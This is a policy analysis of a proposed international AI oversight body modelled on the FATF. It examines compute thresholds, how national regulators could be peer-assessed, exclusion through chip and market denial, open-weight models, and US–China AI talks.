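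Those restrictions could turn opinion against the whole regime. Abungu and colleagues note that many developing countries resisted limits on carbon emissions because they expected them to slow growth, and say these countries may come to see highly capable AI as essential to development too. A government that thought so would be hard to win over with training courses. A guaranteed allowance of cloud computing for every certified state would give it a better reason to join, and the provider could withdraw the allowance if the state lost its certificate.

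## Can a state's oversight of AI be evaluated reliably?

Peer review and certification both depend on assessors who can tell whether a state's regulation is adequate. The FATF has had more than three decades to learn to do this for money laundering. AI assessors would apply untried standards to a technology that changes faster than most laws.

### Thresholds that go out of date

In the sketch by Trager and colleagues, a state must license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. This example threshold was already far below the frontier when the proposal appeared. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released five months earlier, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

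| Threshold or model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the IAIO example |
|---|---|---|
| IAIO example threshold | 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Planned model in Kelland, the invented country | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| EU AI Act threshold for "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| Revoked US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | 100 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

A low compute threshold may be appropriate, depending on what it is meant to catch. A threshold meant to catch a particular danger should fall over time, because better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. A threshold meant to catch only the leading models should rise, because the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Trager and colleagues accept that the figure would need adjusting, but assessors cannot judge whether a state's threshold is adequate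 until the standard-setters decide which purpose it serves.

A fixed threshold would also bring regulators more and more work. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030. These counts leave out later versions built on the same training run, so a regulator could receive many more applications. An agency that examined every model carefully in 2026 might be approving them with little scrutiny by 2030. If assessors visited only every six years, as the FATF's do, the compute used in the largest training runs could grow about 15,000-fold between visits at the recent rate.

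Assessors would find it hard to check compute figures from outside. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI may estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. This method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose compute was known. It estimated DeepSeek-V2's compute at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. If the threshold were 2 × 10²⁴, an assessor relying on that estimate would wrongly conclude that the regulator had missed a model. The IAIO would need the developer's records, or a regulator it trusted to read them.

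Even an exact figure for training compute can mislead a regulator. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of the older GPT-4.5, although developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments. A regulator that relied only on compute for the final run could therefore give the newer and more capable model less attention.

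Trager and colleagues propose revising the standards regularly. They name the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes technical standards for many industries, as an example of a private body that might do this well. The ISO is an odd choice. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes its process as quite slow, with revisions typically every five years, although a committee can start one sooner. Most of its standards are also behind a paywall, which would be awkward for a small regulator that had to follow them.

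Revising the standards faster would also make evaluation harder, because a state could pass under one version and fail under the next without having changed anything. If Kelland let its regulator set the threshold instead of fixing it in law, assessors would have to trust the regulator not to loosen it after they left.

### Standards based on what a model can do

In *AI risk thresholds*, written before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the think tank Centre for Future Generations urged governments to agree on interim international thresholds that combine a compute limit with dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to help synthesize biological agents or copy itself. Experts would first set the thresholds by consensus, as they do in radiology and food safety when data are scarce, and make them more precise later. Governments had accepted at the Seoul summit in 2024 that they had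 a role in identifying such thresholds, but the Paris summit did not set any.

Thresholds based on a model's capabilities are closer to what people fear from AI, but they would be harder for assessors to apply. One regulator might decide that a model helps with biological synthesis because it corrects a student's laboratory protocol. Another might count only a model that could guide a beginner through the whole procedure. Unless the standard also specified the test, both regulators could claim to meet it.

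Testing is the least developed part of AI standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* reports that most early work went into terminology, followed by risk management, with much less on measurement and product testing. The US standards agency, NIST, considered shared testing practices and plans for responding to incidents ready for standardization, but thought methods for interpreting how models work needed more basic research. An early IAIO could therefore check that a regulator made developers manage their risks, but would have few agreed ways to check whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

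### Secrets that assessors cannot see

A regulator can show assessors its budget and legal powers while revealing little sensitive information. Proving that it examined a frontier model properly is harder, because the evidence may include algorithms, data techniques and training settings that rivals would like to have. Trager and colleagues worry that IAIO staff could learn such secrets through their work, or that someone could copy the organization's stored data. They note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets.

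The main safeguard for company secrets is to use the domestic regulator as a "firewall" between the company and the IAIO. This protects the secrets, but it also keeps evidence from the assessors. If a regulator reports that a model cannot help a terrorist build a weapon, the assessors can check that qualified staff ran a test, but they cannot repeat it without access to the model. A careful regulator and a lenient one might therefore produce very similar files.

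When secret information has to reach the IAIO, Trager and colleagues suggest following the IAEA's handling of intelligence. After inspectors discovered secret nuclear sites in Iraq following the Gulf War, the IAEA decided to consider material from national intelligence services when it evaluated states. It had staff sign non-disclosure agreements, let only a few of them see the material, and punished breaches of confidentiality. It also kept its own ability to verify the material. Allison Carnegie, a co-author of the IAIO proposal, and Austin Carson have argued that these protections led states to share more intelligence.

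The IAEA's use of intelligence from governments is only a partial precedent. A government that gives the agency intelligence about another country's nuclear programme usually wants it to act on that information. Under the IAIO, a government would share its own companies' secrets so that assessors could judge its own regulator. It would gain at most a certificate, which it might get without sharing those secrets. Trager and colleagues concede that the leading states will probably withhold some information even where sharing it would serve the public interest.

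Some checks need less access. A regulator that knows how much compute a model used and how it scored on benchmarks can estimate how efficient the developer's algorithms are without seeing them. Tests for bias may not require much secret information either.

The IAIO could also test regulators by giving several of them the same open-weight model, with a dangerous ability deliberately trained into it, and comparing their reports. Trager and colleagues do not propose this, but medical laboratories check their accuracy in a similar way by analysing identical samples. The International Electrotechnical Commission already manages peer reviews among the organizations that test products against its standards. Testing regulators with a planted ability would measure their skill but not their honesty, because a regulator could find the ability and still treat a national champion leniently.

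### Who could do the assessing?

A small number of companies have most of the expertise needed to write AI standards, according to Trager and colleagues, and assessors would need much of the same expertise. ICAO draws on industry experts through the technical panels of its Air Navigation Commission. That works for writing standards, but using industry experts in an evaluation would be harder to defend, because an engineer on loan from one developer might read a regulator's files on a competitor.

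AI safety institutes are a more natural source of assessors. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that they combine technical staff with official standing and already cooperate across borders. By August 2024, the UK, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had set up institutes, and the EU's AI Office did similar work. The paper recommends the institutes for writing standards, not for evaluating states, but its comparison of three possible groups is useful for both tasks.

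| Group writing the standards | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, possibly with other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| A broad group of countries from around the world | Low | High | Low |

The Seoul signatories have a lot of expertise but little legitimacy as assessors. China might reject a bad rating from a team drawn entirely from the United States and its partners, however competent the team was. A worldwide pool of assessors would be easier to accept, but many of its members would have little experience of testing frontier models.

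Institutes also have reasons to rate one another generously. If the British institute assessed Japan one year and the Japanese institute assessed the UK the next, each would have something to gain from being lenient. The British institute also relies on developers to let it test their models. If one of its staff criticized American oversight, US companies might be slower to share their next models with it.

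The IAIO could also run short of assessors. With about 33 reviews a year and five assessors on each team, it would have 165 places to fill. The five institutes and the AI Office would have to provide 27 or 28 people each, while still testing models themselves. But most reviews would cover countries with no frontier developer, and lawyers and experienced regulators from other fields could do much of that work. The few leading AI states have the most to hide, and the IAIO would need its scarce model testers for reviews of those states.

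CFG suggests an approach that would need fewer international staff. Under its "adequacy decisions", a country could admit a model without further checks if another country with adequate AI laws had already declared it low-risk. Each government would assess the other's oversight itself, much as the FAA does in aviation. Large countries might manage this, but small ones would still lack qualified people to do it.

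### What the FATF's 76% measures

Trager and colleagues cite a rise in FATF compliance from 36% of countries to 76%. These figures come from a review by the FATF (2022) of its evaluations since 2013. The review's summary states that 76% of countries had "satisfactorily implemented" the 40 Recommendations, but a chart in the same review presents the 76% as an average of the ratings of 120 jurisdictions. The figure appears to mean that the average jurisdiction had adequate laws for about 30 of the 40 Recommendations, not that three-quarters of countries had met all 40.

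The figure also covers only technical compliance. The FATF's averages for effectiveness are much lower.

| Group | Technical compliance: compliant or largely compliant | Effectiveness: high or substantial |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Other members of the regional bodies | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 jurisdictions | 76% | 21% |

An average of 21% equals about two good ratings out of 11. The FATF's results on supervision matter most for AI, because an IAIO would mainly judge supervisors. Only 10% of countries had effective systems for supervising banks and other regulated businesses. While 52% of countries had adequate laws on company ownership, only 9% were substantially effective in that area. The FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach to passing laws and did not focus on results.

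These averages probably overstate the gap. The FATF raised countries' technical ratings when they improved their laws, but took the effectiveness ratings from the original evaluations, so countries that had since improved their enforcement received no credit for it. Results also take longer to appear than laws. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had completed a risk assessment in the year before the assessors' visit, which left them little time to act on it.

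Trager and colleagues can reply that the IAIO would test enforcement as well as law. The FATF's results support testing both, since an evaluation limited to laws would have missed most of the weaknesses. But the improvement that Trager and colleagues cite is in technical compliance. It suggests that international reviews can get governments to pass laws, but it is much weaker evidence that an IAIO would make AI safer.

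Governments can also try to game an effectiveness test. After this round of evaluations, the FATF changed how it assessed nearly all the outcomes. One change stops countries from earning a better rating with a list of money-laundering cases that have little to do with their main risks. An AI regulator might similarly try to improve its rating by fining small companies for late paperwork. Under a rule like the FATF's, Kelland's fine over 200 missing chips would count for little if its main problem was a developer that skipped safety tests.

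### The three licences and the law in 2026

Applying the example standards to the United States, the European Union and China is a useful test. The results are only illustrative, because no IAIO exists and no state has agreed to the standards.

| Licence required | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | No federal licence; some state rules | Legal duties and enforcement powers, but no approval before release | Security assessment and filing for certain public services |
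| AI firms | None | None | No general licence for training frontier models |
| Data centres | No licence for frontier training | No licence for frontier training | Telecoms licence for commercial operators, with no link to frontier training |

The EU has the most developed rules for general-purpose models. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating the model itself, and requiring the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

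A strict assessor would still fail the EU, because developers do not need permission to train or release a model. A more flexible assessor could accept the Act as a "close substitute" for licensing, which Trager and colleagues allow. Neither assessor would find much of an enforcement record after two months. The IAIO would also have to decide whether to certify the EU or each of its member states. The European Commission is a member of the FATF, but the FATF evaluates EU countries separately.

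The United States would do worse on its national laws, even though many of the leading developers are American. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls, external auditors and board committees. The accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police", is voluntary, so it would earn the United States no credit for technical compliance. The auditors' findings might help show effectiveness if a regulator received them and could act on them.

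California's binding frontier AI law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest of these developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risks, but they do not need the state's approval to release a model. Illinois also has a law, so assessors would have to decide whether separate state laws could together count as a national system. The federal government required an export licence for two Anthropic models in 2026, but this requirement controlled foreign access, not how Anthropic trained or tested the models.

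China has something closer to approval before release. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services offered to the public that could influence public opinion. The measures do not apply to models that companies don't offer to the public, so a company could train a frontier model for its own use without either. The assessments also deal heavily with political content, while the IAIO's standards mainly address other dangers.

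Further Chinese rules, on AI services that interact like humans, took effect in July 2026. As the date approached, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were going to disable custom humanlike agents. Assessors could reasonably take this as evidence that Chinese companies obey their regulators, but it would not show whether those regulators could find a dangerous ability in a frontier model.

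On a strict reading, the United States, the EU and China would all fail, and an IAIO founded now would have to refuse them certificates or relax its example standards. On a flexible reading, the EU and perhaps China would meet part of the requirement for frontier models. Two competent teams could assess the same laws and reach different but defensible results unless the IAIO told them in advance which substitutes for a licence to accept.

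### What the Medicare breach would test

An effectiveness review would have to examine cases like OpenAI's delay in notifying Australia of a breach of the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Assessors would need to know when OpenAI first saw signs of the breach, when it understood that a government system was involved, and when it told anyone outside the company. They would then compare those dates with any legal deadline and ask what the regulator did about the delay.

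The breach affected Australia, but OpenAI is an American company. Since the IAIO would certify the state that oversees the developer, its assessors would mainly evaluate the United States. They would ask whether any US authority could have made OpenAI warn a foreign government sooner. A review of Australia would ask other questions, such as how quickly its agencies could detect a breach and whether they knew whom to contact at the company.

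California's law shows why a reporting deadline might not be enough. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a breach of a health portal might not qualify. Even if it did, a report to California would not necessarily reach Australia, so a company could meet every deadline and still leave the affected government uninformed. In that case, the assessors should attribute the failure to the rules rather than to the officials enforcing them.

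A single late incident report from a company would not be enough to fail a country. Assessors would also need to know how many other incidents companies had reported, how promptly, and how many the regulator had discovered itself. Otherwise, a country that investigates delays and publishes its findings could look worse than one that never hears about them.

Much of the evidence would be in OpenAI's logs and internal messages. Under the firewall, the IAIO would depend on a US regulator to obtain and examine them. If no regulator had the power to do so, the assessors would have to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of when it knew.

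## Would exclusion change the behaviour of the leading AI states?

The IAIO's penalty works only if states need certified markets and suppliers badly enough to change their laws. Trager and colleagues think the threat of being cut off would give "all states" an incentive to join and stay in compliance. That is plausible for countries that buy their AI abroad or host data centres full of imported chips, but doubtful for the United States and China, which build most of the leading models and whose regulation matters most.

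### States that buy AI

Most countries can neither train a frontier model nor host one. A 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (cited in Gomes, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026) found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, the sites where cloud companies rent out computing, and that 30 of those countries offered GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Companies elsewhere usually send their data to a provider abroad or run a limited model on ordinary servers.

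Exclusion should work well against a country with no frontier developer and no large data centre. Its banks and hospitals may rely on hosted models, which run on a provider's computers and reach customers over the internet, and it could not build replacements for many years. Compliance would also be fairly cheap, because the country would have almost nothing to license.

But for the same reason, its compliance would achieve little at first. The main benefit would be to stop a reckless developer from moving there later to escape rules elsewhere. If the government refused to comply, the penalty would fall on hospitals and businesses that had no part in frontier development.

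The import ban would hardly affect countries that sell little AI abroad. Pressure on them would have to come from withholding cloud services and models, but Trager and colleagues treat export controls as an optional addition. The main suppliers would also have to act together, because if China stayed outside the scheme, Chinese companies could take the lost customers. Gomes expects restrictions to shift demand in this way towards providers outside Western regulation.

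### States that host data centres

Exclusion is most likely to change the behaviour of states that host large data centres but design neither the chips nor the models. These states need a steady supply of new chips, which few companies can provide, and they usually need foreign customers too. Adopting a licensing law would cost them little compared with being unable to upgrade their data centres.

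Losing access to new chips would quickly hamper the training of leading models. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a data centre that can train a leading model in three months today would need 15 months to train next year's equivalent, and more than six years to train the equivalent from the year after.

Running finished models depends less on new chips than training does. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, which would only have halved the cost over that period. Most of the saving must have come from other sources, such as smaller models and better software, and many of those improvements also work on old chips. A host that lost its chip supply could therefore keep selling computing for everyday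 AI use, and the financial penalty would be smaller than one would expect from the effect on training.

The United States already uses chip policy to influence what happens in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department took steps to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing to Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An IAIO would set a different condition, that the host government license and inspect the data centre.

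Host countries have some bargaining power. Chip companies want the sales, and American cloud companies may want the host's land and electricity. A supplier government might overlook a host's weak regulation to protect its companies' investment, particularly if it expected a rival to take their place.

### What each kind of denial can reach

The four kinds of denial affect different countries, so a threat that works on a buyer may do nothing to a builder.

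| What certified states withhold | States that buy AI | States that host data centres | States that build frontier models or chips | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Little immediate effect | Strong effect on training, weaker on everyday use | Strong if they depend on foreign chips; weak against the United States | Installed chips, smuggling and rival manufacturers |
| Cloud services | Strong where there are few local GPUs | Limited, unless foreign companies run the data centres | Limited, although it closes one way round chip controls | Providers in uncertified states |
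| Hosted models | Strong at first | Moderate, since hosts can run open-weight models | Weak, since they have their own | Open-weight models |
| Product markets | Weak, since they sell little AI | Moderate if they sell computing abroad | Potentially strong, but only if most large markets take part | Home sales, uncertified buyers and AI hidden in other goods |

Withholding chips and cloud services together would do more than withholding either alone, because a developer that can't buy chips can otherwise rent them through the cloud. For a country with its own chips and models, losing markets for its products is the only serious threat, and that threat depends on other governments being willing to give up those products.

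### Who could exclude the United States?

Kelland, the invented country in the earlier examples, joins when certified markets buy enough of its AI. The United States is itself one of the markets other countries fear losing. Gomes cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. If every other country cut off the United States, they would have about a quarter of that computing power between them, or about a tenth without China.

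A few allies make things that American AI companies cannot easily replace, such as Taiwan's advanced chips and the Dutch machines needed to make them. Withholding either would hurt American developers far more than banning their software would. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and Washington has already claimed authority over foreign chips made with American technology. It is hard to imagine these governments taking such a risk over the lack of an American licensing law.

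The European Union can use its AI Act against a single model in Europe, whatever the developer's home government does. A company that improved its safety testing to keep European customers would probably use the improved tests elsewhere too, since it sells much the same model everywhere. Banning all American AI because the United States was uncertified would do more damage, since it would punish careful companies along with reckless ones, deprive European businesses of tools they use, and invite retaliation.

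The current US government is unlikely to join willingly. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's preferred term for advanced AI. He also said that "we have to watch it", which could allow for some domestic oversight, but hardly for an international body that judges American regulators. US politics could change, and one Democratic member of Congress has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. But American voters or an accident would do more to bring about such a change than pressure from abroad.

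### Shared interests and the talks with China

Trager and colleagues concede that the leading AI states have less in common than the nuclear powers do. Aviation is also an easier case, because no government benefits when its own airliners crash. Each leading AI state, however, may hope to gain wealth and military strength by getting ahead.

Trager and colleagues propose making membership worthwhile even for rivals. A leading state would gain some protection from unsafe AI built elsewhere and keep access to an international market with consistent rules. It would also keep its companies' designs away from foreign inspectors and its military AI outside the regime. They consider existing models of civilian regulation "compatible with states' interests". These benefits are a reasonable argument for joining if the other great power joins too, but they give neither much reason to join first.

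During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, with the next round of talks due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said a first AI dialogue had already taken place in September as part of the trade talks. The US administration, however, described the November talks as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

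UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said that the two sides had confirmed the November round for the 27th. By early December, there was no clear public sign that they had held or cancelled it.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement concerns military AI, which the IAIO would not cover.

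The planned agenda for the dialogue is closer to the IAIO's work. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. He also suggested that they might discuss uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak). Neither government wants a terrorist group to have those capabilities, so they share at least one interest similar to the nuclear powers' interest in keeping the bomb from others. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that could be the start of a common standard.

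So far, though, the talks offer China nothing in return for better regulation. Bessent's proposal for an incident alert system did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Under the IAIO, by contrast, a state would improve its oversight partly to gain access to chips. A China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. Beijing would probably want some relief from those restrictions before it let foreigners assess its regulators.

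Washington shows little sign of offering it. Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead. China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in negotiating wider rules, while Trump rejects global regulation altogether.

China can also retaliate. After the September summit, the United States and China were still working on American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). A coalition that cut China off from AI could expect further shortages, which would hurt some members more than others.

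Many Asian countries would also be reluctant to take part. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said in December that the United States did not demand that the region's governments make an "existential choice" between it and China. He was talking about the balance of power, but if China remained uncertified and certification required members to enforce the bans, those countries would face something close to that choice in AI.

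### How open-weight models weaken the threat

A government that loses access to hosted models can use open-weight ones instead. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

Suppose certified states cut a country off from their hosted models on 1 January. If the four-month gap held, by early May its companies could download models about as good as the ones they had lost. They would stay about four months behind after that, but most businesses could tolerate the delay, and a government would be unlikely to rewrite its laws to avoid it.

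The delay matters more for dangerous abilities. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, a gap of four to seven months gives software companies time to use it and fix the flaws before everyone else has a similar model. Denial could therefore be worthwhile as a safety measure even if it failed to make governments regulate.

The gap is also likely to be wider for countries with little hardware. The largest open-weight models need data-centre chips, so a country without them would have to rent computing abroad or use smaller models. Withholding chips and cloud services would make hosted models harder to replace, but people could still use the smaller models, some of which run on ordinary consumer computers.

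The effect of exclusion depends heavily on whether the countries whose companies publish open-weight models join the regime. Two prominent families of these models, DeepSeek and Qwen, come from China. If China stayed outside, its developers could keep supplying countries that the certified states had cut off. If it joined, its regulator would have to license the release of new frontier models and could refuse to let companies publish their weights, which might widen the gap.

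### Does restricting access make AI safer?

Gomes argues that restricting access can move risks elsewhere instead of reducing them. If governments restrict models without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to use AI through informal channels, countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and customers to move to providers not covered by Western rules. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI than before.

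As evidence for this, he notes that US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. By 2025, the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of which users had adapted from others.

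The evidence shows that people get round restrictions, but not how much difference the restrictions still make. At an assumed $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would pass the IAIO's example threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six days, but they would need more than seven years for a training run as large as Grok 4's. Smuggling on that scale would defeat a low threshold but not provide enough compute to keep up with the leading developers. The Gartner survey is even less relevant, because an employee who ignores an office policy is in a very different position from a country that has lost its supplier.

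Gomes also points out that further training can remove the safeguards from hosted models as well as open-weight ones, if the provider lets customers do it. Restricting open-weight models would therefore leave part of the problem unsolved. A defender of restrictions could answer that a provider can watch for such training on its own computers and close the account, but nobody can do that once someone has downloaded the model.

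Gomes proposes instead to allow wide access and build the safeguards into the hardware. Chips could, for example, keep verifiable records of large training runs and limit the work they do for users who refuse such checks. An international institution with a role similar to the IAEA's would support the system. Replacing the chips already in use would take years, and Gomes acknowledges that older hardware is a problem. The checks might not cover small models on personal computers at all.

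He expects more people to stay within supervised systems if governments combine restrictions with subsidized access to monitored cloud services, and he does not claim that every restriction fails. This is a useful criticism of the IAIO, which would leave a state without certified suppliers while it awaited assessment, with no guarantee of access afterwards. Monitored cloud access during the wait would give the state's companies less reason to look for other suppliers, and the IAIO could still withhold the chips needed for frontier training.

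### Would denial create rival suppliers?

The American controls on chip sales to China, in force since October 2022, are the closest thing to a trial of denying chips to a leading AI state. They show how a large country may respond when it expects its supplier to remain hostile, but they are not a fair test of certification, because China could not have regained access by regulating its developers better.

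By November 2026, the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. Bessent, who had an interest in making American policy look successful, reported a "paucity of orders" for it as the Chinese tried to build their own "chip stack". He thought they were probably many years behind. If Chinese companies pass over a better foreign chip because they or their government want a domestic one, permission to buy the foreign chip has become a weaker reward.

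Denying a country chips helps rival manufacturers by giving them customers. A Chinese chipmaker that would normally lose sales to Nvidia can sell to companies that cannot legally buy Nvidia's best products. It earns money to improve its chips, and programmers learn to write software for them. Developers can also use larger numbers of weaker chips, which takes more electricity and equipment. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 despite severe export restrictions, and claimed that R1 rivalled the leading closed models.

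Few other countries could build a chip industry, but they could buy chips from China once it had enough to export. The certified states would then lose influence over data-centre hosts, first over those that run models and later perhaps over those that train them. If Bessent's estimate is right, the threat of exclusion would remain useful for many years, though hosts that only wanted to run finished models could switch sooner because they would not need the best chips.

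Certified states could also try to slow this down by withholding chipmaking equipment, but the countries that make the equipment do not always agree. The Netherlands is home to ASML, a leading manufacturer of these machines. In late November 2026, the Dutch foreign minister said export controls were his own country's decision and opposed an American bill to tighten restrictions on selling such equipment to China, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

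Countries that can avoid exclusion by improving their laws should be less likely to build rival chip industries than countries under a permanent ban, because a licensing system costs far less than a chip industry. But IAIO members could still refuse to sell chips to a certified state for geopolitical reasons, so China would have good reason to keep building its own even if it passed the assessment. A guaranteed right to buy chips would weaken that motive, but the United States would have to give up controls it now uses against its main rival.

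## How have researchers and governments received the idea?

Researchers have borrowed the FATF's standards and peer reviews more readily than the IAIO's certificates. Several later papers cite the IAIO proposal, but often only in a sentence or two that lists it among other options. Some of the more careful assessments of the FATF as a model for AI come from people who study international organizations and finance, in a collection that Microsoft published.

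### Microsoft's comparison of existing bodies

In October 2023, two months after the IAIO proposal appeared, Microsoft invited specialists in aviation, nuclear power, climate science, particle physics and finance to a workshop at its Redmond campus. Their chapters appear in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024). Microsoft had a stake in the debate, since it employed two people who had co-written the IAIO proposal and it rents out the kind of computing that many of these schemes would regulate.

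Julia Morse, a political scientist who has written a book on the FATF's lists, thinks governments should choose a model by asking what stops them from cooperating. If they do not yet agree that AI is dangerous, they might begin with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments. If they agree on the danger and good practice would deal with it, a standards body like the Basel Committee for banks might be enough. The FATF and ICAO suit a harder case, in which governments agree on some risks but expect some states to ignore the rules, so somebody outside the organization has to penalize those states.

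By that test, the FATF model fits some AI risks better than others. Most governments would agree that nobody should use AI to make biological weapons. Morse suggests starting with such a subject and leaving military AI until later. Governments agree much less on whether the race to build more capable models is itself dangerous.

Morse links the success of the FATF, ICAO and the IAEA to support from powerful countries, above all the United States. A leading state needs the technical expertise to write standards and a market large enough to enforce them. The United States has both in AI, but President Trump opposes international regulation of it. The EU has a large market and an AI law, but few of the leading developers. The IAIO therefore lacks the support of a leading state, which the three older bodies had.

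Morse sees the FATF's informality as an advantage, arguing that states revise standards more willingly and accept closer monitoring when the standards have no legal force. The number of organizations founded by treaty grew from 66 in 1945 to 313 at the end of the Cold War. Since then, governments have turned to informal bodies, whose number has more than doubled to almost 150.

That argument supports peer review better than it supports the IAIO. A government may open its files to assessors if a bad report will only embarrass it, but become more guarded if the same report could close its export markets. The FATF's lists do harm the countries on them, but the present lists date from 2010, 21 years after the FATF was founded, so its founders did not have to accept them in order to join.

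Morse also thinks governments can act before they agree on definitions. After the September 2001 attacks, the UN Security Council required states to pass laws against terrorism without defining it, while the General Assembly has spent more than 20 years negotiating a comprehensive convention. Governments could similarly start work on AI before agreeing what counts as "frontier". Under the IAIO they could not put off defining the term for long, because a developer has to know whether its model needs a licence.

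Christina Parajon Skinner of the Wharton School is more sceptical about informal bodies. In her account, financial regulators set up the FATF and similar organizations by agreement among themselves, without authority from their legislatures. The FATF's mandate creates no legal obligations, but members commit to carrying out its Recommendations. In the United States, a standard agreed abroad is not binding until an agency makes it a domestic rule through a process that includes public comment. Skinner warns that legislators sometimes object to the influence of these bodies, and that stricter standards are more likely to raise doubts about their legitimacy.

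A standard that countries had to meet before selling their AI abroad would be among the strictest. The IAIO could begin without a treaty, as the FATF did, but legislatures would probably still have to pass the licensing laws and trade bans, and they could refuse.

Skinner also worries about the influence of special interests. Outsiders cannot easily find out who sits on the working groups that draft financial standards, so they cannot tell whose interests the members serve. The risk would be greater in AI, where a few companies have most of the expertise the drafters would need.

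According to Skinner, the FATF has had more trouble than the Basel Committee in getting countries to comply. Basel's rules matter mainly in countries with large international banks, while money launderers can operate in many more places, including countries with little capacity or will to stop them. Frontier AI currently looks more like Basel's problem, since few countries have leading developers, but it would look more like the FATF's if frontier models became cheap to build.

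The volume's chapter on ICAO, by the lawyers David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz, describes what can happen when members' interests diverge. ICAO has done best on safety, which all its members want. On aircraft emissions, the EU lost patience with ICAO's progress and drew up an emissions trading scheme that would also cover foreign airlines. ICAO then agreed on a compromise, but China and Russia refused to commit to its voluntary first phase, which runs through 2026, arguing that the targets would be unfair to developing countries.

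An IAIO would face some issues like air safety, such as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists, and others more like emissions targets, such as limiting a leading state's own developers.

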